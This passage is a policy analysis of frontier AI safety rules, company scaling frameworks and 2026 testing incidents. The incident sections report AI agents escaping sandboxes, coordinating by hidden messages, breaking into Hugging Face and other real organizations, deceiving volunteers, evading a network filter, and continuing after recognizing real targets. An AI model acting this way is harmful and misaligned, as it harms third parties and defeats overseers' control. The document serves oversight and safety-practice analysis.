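The first report covers what happened and what the company has done about it. If the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days after the incident ends. The code gives companies the most time to file the first report for some kinds of harm to people, probably because it can take longer to trace an illness to a model than to notice a power failure.

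California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). All three states require a warning within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

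The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Suppose that during training, an AI agent copies its model's weights to an outside server and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the European code would have five days to report this. In California and New York, the loss of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company might still have to report the copying if the model deceived the company to get past its controls and thereby materially increased the risk of catastrophe. If the agent used a server connection that someone had left open, the company would probably not have to report it. SB 1047 did not make reporting depend on an injury.

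The two states' statutes also leave unclear when a model in training becomes a frontier model. They define a frontier developer as one that has started training, but a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If something goes wrong while a checkpoint is still below that figure, the developer could argue that the checkpoint is not yet a frontier model, and the state could reply that the law clearly covers training runs that have only begun. A regulation could resolve the question in advance.

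### Federal law and the states

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to override the statute with a new law, or a court would have to strike it down.

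Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley, saw a conflict between New York's separate requirements and the administration's wish for one comprehensive federal law. Congress had not passed one when Illinois acted in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine argued that the three states had by then created a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them.

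California and New York have prepared for a federal incident reporting system. Each state's responsible office can designate a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then report incidents under that rule. New York would still require copies of the reports. This arrangement covers only incident reporting, so a company would still have to publish a framework.

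### How a company turns the duties into a document

METR drafted a framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. The November 2025 version marks which passages come from each. METR warned that the draft might not fully comply with either and did not represent METR's view of what would be safe enough.

The draft turns the code's open-ended trigger points into a schedule. The developer begins its risk assessment when pretraining starts, then runs short evaluations at every doubling of effective compute and after each later phase of training. It also tests before giving more teams access, adding tools or using the model for important internal work, and again after a surprising benchmark result. METR left the reasons for these choices blank because the code requires each company to justify them.

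METR's safeguards go further than the laws. A model reaches the lower threshold for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before a company begins developing such a model, it needs security that can stop most attackers from stealing the weights. At the higher threshold, where the tasks would take 40 hours, the company needs protection against sophisticated state attackers and has to tell government cybersecurity agencies what it expects the model to be able to do.

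The company must therefore forecast the model's abilities before training begins. If it expects the model to complete 20-hour tasks and the model can complete 40-hour tasks, training will have begun with security that is too weak. The tests at each doubling can reveal this error during the run, but someone may already have stolen an earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28. It serves as the document that California requires and as a public summary of OpenAI's framework for the EU. It contains three risk tiers each for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. It also names the OpenAI companies responsible under each law. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as having reached it, which is a cautious way to handle uncertain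 test scores.

The framework is much less definite about testing during a training run. OpenAI commits to testing models before deployment, but the risk assessment "may" also take place during development. Short evaluations may happen "from time to time", for example when OpenAI releases an updated model or suspects that its risks have changed. The framework does not mention a compute interval, a checkpoint or a test result that would stop training. It forbids deployment if the remaining risk is too high, but does not forbid further training as clearly.

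Some passages of OpenAI's public document are also looser than the European code. The code excuses a company from the six-month update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and users have not changed. OpenAI excuses itself if the capabilities have not "materially" changed, and does not mention tendencies or access. The code also requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to influence elections. OpenAI's document has none for that risk and describes the company's approach as exploratory. OpenAI argues, perhaps correctly, that monitoring after release controls manipulation better than testing before it, but the code requires both.

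Because the document is a summary, the version for the AI Office may be more specific, but only officials can check. The same is true of OpenAI's incident response plan. The framework outlines how staff detect, investigate and report an incident, and commits OpenAI to reporting within the legal deadlines, but it does not specify who can halt a run or how quickly.

The contrast with METR's draft shows how much freedom the laws leave companies. A company can commit to testing at every doubling or reserve the right to test when it sees fit, and either policy can serve as its framework unless a regulator objects.

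### The duties side by side

The European column gives the duties of companies that have signed the code.

| | European Union | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Before training | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will qualify, which may fall before or during training | No filing for the run; established large developers already need a framework | Disclosure statement on file; established large developers already need a framework | From 2028, established large developers already need a framework |
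| During training | Framework within four weeks of notice; tests at points the company chooses; development continues only if the company judges the risk acceptable | Company follows its own framework | Company follows its own framework | Company follows its own framework from 2028 |
| Before release | Full assessment; report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Public report before or at release | Public report before or at release | Public report |
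| After release | Report updated at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; framework review every 12 months | Framework review every year | Framework review every year | Framework update every year from 2028 |
| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
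| Internal use | Part of the risk assessment; no separate report | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Regular summaries |
| Outside checks | Outside evaluators before release, with exceptions | Company describes how it uses them | Company describes how it uses them | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Must a regulator approve the plan before training? | No | No | No | No |

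## Company frameworks revised and graded, 2025 to mid-2026

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each tied their first test schedules to growth in effective compute, but dropped this approach in later versions of their policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now assess a model mainly when they release it or when its abilities change noticeably, while Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

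### OpenAI's automated tests

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Under the first version, OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. It now tests before each "covered" deployment. Covered deployments include every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it. They also include major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

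OpenAI was releasing models more often because advances in reasoning had allowed it to improve them with less training. To keep up, it automated its routine tests and set an alert threshold for each in advance. Experts periodically study whether the automated tests are still reliable. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can request such a study. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, although the board of directors can reverse the decision.

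OpenAI tests a checkpoint during training only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This saves effort on clearly harmless models. But if the forecasts miss a sudden jump in ability, this rule won't require any tests during training.

The policy has two capability thresholds for each danger. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs strong security during development and other safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to halt further development of any Critical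 model until it had done so.

The rule also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the company needs the safeguards before such a model reaches that level. This is the closest the policy comes to a requirement before training, but OpenAI did not commit to making a forecast before every training run.

OpenAI would look for two signs that a model had reached the Critical level for AI research. The first, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, is meant to give earlier warning. The second, which appears only after the fact, is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. After three months at that pace, OpenAI's models would have made 15 months of progress by the 2024 standard.

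Version 2 also gave safety drills a lower priority. OpenAI preferred to have testers attack its safeguards continuously. Such testing can show whether a filter holds, but it doesn't give staff practice in stopping a training run or withdrawing a model, which the UK government had recommended rehearsing.

### Google DeepMind's assessments after material changes

Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. Under version 3.0, published on September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind instead assesses a new frontier model's risks when it first releases the model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It checks for these changes with automated benchmarks and other capability tests, for example at the end of a pretraining run.

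Google DeepMind reasoned that a material change in a model's abilities may undermine the earlier argument that its risks were acceptable. Like the European code's trigger points, this rule can cover gains that a compute interval would miss. But the company did not say how large a gain must be to count as material. It also did not say whether it compares a new version with the last one it fully assessed, as Anthropic did from 2024, or only with the previous one. Comparing only with the previous version would let many small updates escape assessment.

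Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to give warning if a model might reach a capability threshold before the next risk assessment. An outsider could work out how large the safety buffer had to be when the interval was sixfold, but can't now that the next assessment has no fixed date or size. Google DeepMind can test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer, but it judges for itself whether that has happened.

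Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework requires nothing specific before training. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as helping with cyberattacks, the company can continue developing it as long as its weights are adequately secured. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. For models that speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before large-scale internal use.

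On April 17, 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added a note to its announcement of version 3, introducing "tracked capability levels" that are lower than the existing thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, these levels prompt a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant. The revision also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups that do not work for a government. The new levels allow the company to act earlier, provided it tests the model in time to detect that a level has been reached.

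### Anthropic's risk reports and roadmaps

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, and had amended it four times by July 8. Before the rewrite, Anthropic promised a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. It now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

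Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds above. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the model's first use, so a slow internal review delays the deadline.

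Besides test scores, Anthropic must include in each Risk Report an account of how its models could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it has, how much risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose important departures from the practices described in the previous report. The chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve it too.

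The policy therefore sets a calendar interval for the reports but none for tests during a training run. It also doesn't require a test plan or a safety case before training. Anthropic said it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It had also found lists of required safeguards for future models too rigid, so it now asks what a convincing argument for safety would have to show.

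The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027 for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, after a comparison with reward programs that ran from April to September. The deadline and standard of comparison make this goal easier to check than a promise to improve, though Anthropic assessed the result itself.

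Anthropic also revised its thresholds. The one for AI research now includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly helped cause it. In July the company clarified that the overall pace has to rise for a model to cross this threshold, and that it is not enough that progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define. In February the company had already said that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached the threshold then in force, and that the necessary judgments were more subjective than it would like.

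### The dropped promise to pause

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version makes the commitment to delay depend on what competitors do. It applies in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

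- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

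If Anthropic and one careless rival are both about to build such a model, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its rival has no strong safety measures. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but had not crossed the research threshold would not trigger either commitment. Anthropic said it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and an April amendment made clear that it remained free to do so.

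Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, added that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. The writer also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not.

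In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. The research organization GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and how other companies reacted.

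The dispute continued into the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reported that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, had included the abandoned commitment in a list of reasons to doubt its priorities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a loss for safety, but outsiders cannot tell from them what it would do the next time, which the commitment was meant to establish in advance.

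The argument about rivals has some force, because a pause by one company may do little good if others rush ahead. But it is weaker for dangers inside the company that pauses. If an AI agent is likely to escape from Anthropic's computers during training, delaying the training prevents that accident whatever competitors do.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take rivals' behavior into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are. Google DeepMind may consider its security adequate if it matches the security around other models with similar capabilities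 or risks.

These conditions require little when the rival's safeguards are weak. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI would then have to rely on its own judgment that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk.

### The schedules side by side

| Policy | Main schedule | Events that require an assessment or analysis | During training | Required before training |
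|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Automated tests before each covered deployment | Major changes in use; unexpected gains | A checkpoint, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release | Nothing for every run; safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts a Critical model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Risk assessment at first external release | New capabilities or material gains in later versions | Benchmarks, for example after a training run | Nothing specific |
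| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk Report every three to six months | A much more capable release; a much riskier internal model | No set interval | Nothing for every run; delay in two cases that depend on rivals |

METR's 2025 comparison also covered Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All but xAI described when or how often they would evaluate their models, and all four had a procedure for updating their policies. Of the four, only Meta and Microsoft stated conditions for halting development. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so those conditions could still leave the companies a great deal of discretion.

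### What six months means now

A fixed interval between evaluations protects less when models improve faster. One measure of their progress is the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
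| 7 months | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 3.4x |
| 2 months | 2.8x | 8x | 11x |

With a doubling time of four months, if a model can complete ten-hour tasks at one assessment, its successor six months later would be able to complete 28-hour tasks. The seven-month column matters for Anthropic's reports. If two reports appear six months apart and each describes the situation 30 days before publication, the newest information in the first is seven months old when the second comes out. The separate analyses of new models can fill this gap if Anthropic recognizes in time that one is due.

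The same calculation shows where an alert threshold has to be. METR's draft policy set its higher cyberattack threshold at tasks that would take an expert 40 hours. A company that assessed its models every six months would need an alert at about 14 hours, because a model just below that point could reach 40 hours by the next assessment. If responding took another month, the alert would have to be at about 12 hours. With a doubling time of two months, the figures would fall to 5 hours and 3.5 hours.

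Testing at set increases in effective compute partly adjusts to the pace of progress, since faster growth brings the next test forward. In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold, or ninefold in six months instead of threefold. Under the old 4x rule, the faster pace would have required at least one full assessment within those six months. The maximum time between Risk Reports does not change with the pace of progress.

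The company can publish sooner than the maximum, but it has to notice the acceleration first. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had not always recognized faster model development immediately and might fail to do so again. It was also considering further changes to its policy to preserve human control over frontier model development.

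### The case for flexibility, and the grades

Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and left less time to improve their methods. It also found that detailed testing rules could become outdated when researchers discovered new techniques. These are good reasons to replace a particular test or allow more time for an expert study, but weaker reasons for having no fixed trigger during training, because a company could still run quick automated tests at set points.

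SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' policies on how much they promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI's researchers weighted the criteria, so the totals partly reflect their view of what matters most. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

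Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

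The large governance gap is encouraging in one respect, because companies can copy many of these practices without solving a scientific problem. Any company can appoint an executive to oversee risk, yet the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers suggested that risk analysis, where even the best practices reached only 39%, might depend on methods still in development.

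Other weaknesses directly affect test plans. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they tended to use words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders reading such a policy cannot predict how the company will respond to a bad test result, or tell later whether it followed the policy.

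The researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. They accepted that a company may have good reasons to adapt its policy, but argued that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell a justified change from a backward step. They also warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the 34% applies to an earlier policy that still contained the promise to pause.

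These grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The scores also involve the graders' judgment. A low score shows that the public has little to hold the company to, though its tests may still be good.

### Late tests and an unnoticed gap

Anthropic, which received the highest grade, has also published some of the clearest evidence of lapses. In its 2024 review, it disclosed that one set of evaluations was three days late and, more importantly, that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area of risk to establish the 6x safety buffer. It had no method for predicting the buffer with confidence and relied on observation and rough estimates, so even tests run on time could have failed to show that the promised margin existed.

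A larger failure came to light in 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the company's August Risk Report, reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not worked for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 vetted contractors used these platforms, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A software setting intended only for employees had switched off both the filters and the logs, so the company's monitoring systems received no record of the conversations.

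The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. When Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. After finding the problem, it used one of its models to search the affected conversations. The search flagged 1,197 as suspicious, and people read 62 of those closely. Anthropic found no clear malicious use but concluded that other unknown problems were now more likely. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

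More frequent capability tests would not have found this fault, because it was in the safeguards and affected only one route to the models. A test plan can address such faults by listing every route to a model, including those for contractors and testers, and scheduling a harmless test request on each. If the filter does not respond or the request does not appear in the logs, staff know within days that something is wrong. The recurring report still had some value, because Anthropic had to disclose departures from its stated safeguards and readers could compare the August account with February's.

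Outside review of the August report was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. The review appeared on October 20, more than nine weeks after the report.

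Anthropic's policy describes a stronger form of review, in which outside experts see an almost unredacted report and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. This review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. METR expected different terms for its future reviews because Anthropic had since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

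## Incidents during testing and training in 2026

Anthropic's filters on the contractor platforms were off by mistake, but in the cyberattack tests behind most of the incidents in this section, developers and evaluators had deliberately switched filters off to measure the models' full abilities. They relied on the test environment, or on the models' own restraint, to protect everyone else.

### OpenAI's July evaluation

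In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers can use, and of a research model of similar size that it did not intend to release. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. The models could fetch the software packages they needed from a shared internal service, which was connected to the internet.

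The plan assumed that this service would supply only packages and that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. But the agents used it to message one another and access the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

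OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the sandbox by combining previously unknown flaws in the shared service, so another check might not have found the way out. But in its plan, OpenAI could have treated the service as the most likely weak point, because it linked the sandbox to the internet.

Another problem was that the test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products do, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join in. A test plan can reduce this risk by removing tasks that nobody has shown to be solvable, or by not deducting points when an agent reports that a task is impossible.

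### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and the dates OpenAI gives support this conclusion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the shared service; around this time an internal team notices both the messages and forbidden internet access |
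| June 27 | A security monitor raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Cyberattack tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents are on the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
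| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitor alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The staff who responded on June 27 had already worked out that agents were leaving one another messages, but for more than a month this information did not reach the people who could have kept the tests switched off. The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. On July 5 and 6, the responders repaired the weaknesses they knew about but did not address the agents' tendency to look for another way out. The agents found one about a day after the tests resumed.

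Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarized its timeline. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the agents nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's main systems. OpenAI's investigation had started with an alert from a separate intrusion into its own systems, and it connected the two intrusions only when it compared evidence with Hugging Face.

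By July 23, staff had reported that all work with this family of research models had stopped, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint. A plan to halt a model therefore needs an up-to-date list of every copy and where it is running.

### What the model had learned in training

Similar behavior had earned rewards during the research model's training. OpenAI had unintentionally included some broken tasks. On May 8, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. In other tasks, agents were rewarded for succeeding by unauthorized means, which made them more likely to try such means again.

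OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and that serious unauthorized communication had also risen sharply. If OpenAI had measured this at checkpoints, it might have seen the trend before the July evaluation. The invented company would have missed it too, because under its plan it only counts how many hacking tasks the model solves during RL runs.

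OpenAI described the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It is hard to accept that this combination was rare, because agents in its systems had been facing impossible tasks and leaving each other messages since May, and they reached the internet before and after the repair.

### One contractor and several developers

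OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyberattack tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during exercises that involved attacking fictional companies.

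The exercises ran in environments supplied by Irregular, an Israeli security-testing company. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet without either company knowing. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude could reach the internet without exploiting an unknown flaw. Trying to open a web page from inside the environment before the first run would probably have revealed the problem.

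Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though the evidence is mixed. In four runs that affected the same organization, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the systems were real, but this did not make it stop. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and a plan should not depend on the model making the right choice.

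On July 27, three days after finding the incidents, Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organizations. By July 30 it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August a much wider search found a fourth incident, which the July review had missed. It involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, at least six months before it was found. All four incidents occurred in environments built by the same partner, according to Anthropic.

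According to EDRM (2026), a legal-technology organization, Irregular also ran the environments in an incident that Meta disclosed about a week after Anthropic's announcement, and in a separate incident involving OpenAI models, which OpenAI reported on August 4. Irregular attributed Meta's incident to the same problem as Anthropic's. A Google case also arose in tests run with an outside firm. When several developers use one contractor, a single mistake can affect them all, and each may assume that another has checked the setup.

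### The British tests with open internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, deliberately connected its tests to the internet so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker could. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks. ComplexDiscovery rightly distinguished this case from a sandbox escape, because no agent broke out of its sandbox.

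AISI had assumed that the agents would not use their internet access against real people. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, including an attempt to deceive volunteers into accepting harmful code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, because earlier models with safety training had not clearly needed such instructions. It had judged open access an acceptable risk for those models and admitted that it had not reconsidered that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

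In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation. Fixing broken tasks would probably have helped OpenAI and AISI, but neither could rely on it to prevent such misbehavior.

The unauthorized actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour it ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. This was by far the fastest response to a first alert, but it involved some luck, because an agent using a less conspicuous connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI notified GitHub, the software platform involved, before publishing its account on August 4.

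### The Medicare portal and the September training run

In June, OpenAI's models accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. Better monitoring would not have prevented this delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access.

Another failure occurred during training on September 20, when an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work with its most capable models. Twenty-five days before the incident, it had described the stricter network controls it was introducing after the Hugging Face attack. As in July, OpenAI had assumed that its restrictions would keep agents off the internet.

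### How long people took to find out

| Case | Began | Developer or evaluator found out | Affected parties heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 8 | July 19–20 | July 20 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 24 | From July 27 |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | By August 4 |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June | August | September 10 |

Anthropic, and OpenAI in the case of its July evaluation, took much longer to find the problem than to tell those affected. The reporting deadlines in the European code and the state laws would not have sped up discovery, because they start only once a company discovers or suspects an incident.

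All three organizations kept records of what their agents were doing, but nobody read them in time. OpenAI already used automated monitors to check models' reasoning in many frontier training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the July evaluation. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. AISI relied on general network monitoring, and Anthropic acknowledged that watching its test logs in real time would have helped.

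### Measuring full ability without removing every protection

Other protections can stay in place when evaluators switch off the filters. A monitor can track what an agent does without stopping it, and evaluators can tell the agent which systems are off limits. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A developer that keeps such instructions in a test should check whether they also lower the capability score.

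The invented company's plan calls for a test environment with "no internet access", which is also what Anthropic believed it had. The entry should specify who tries to reach the internet from inside, how often, and which shared services they check. The plan also has a security firm repeat ten of the tasks but does not assign responsibility for the firm's environment. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection and read the logs. A contract could name who does each job and give each company the authority to stop a run.

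### Why the reports give no failure rate

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organizations responsible for them. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face case, because the victim disclosed the attack and went to the police before OpenAI said anything.

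METR provided the main independent check on OpenAI's account. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

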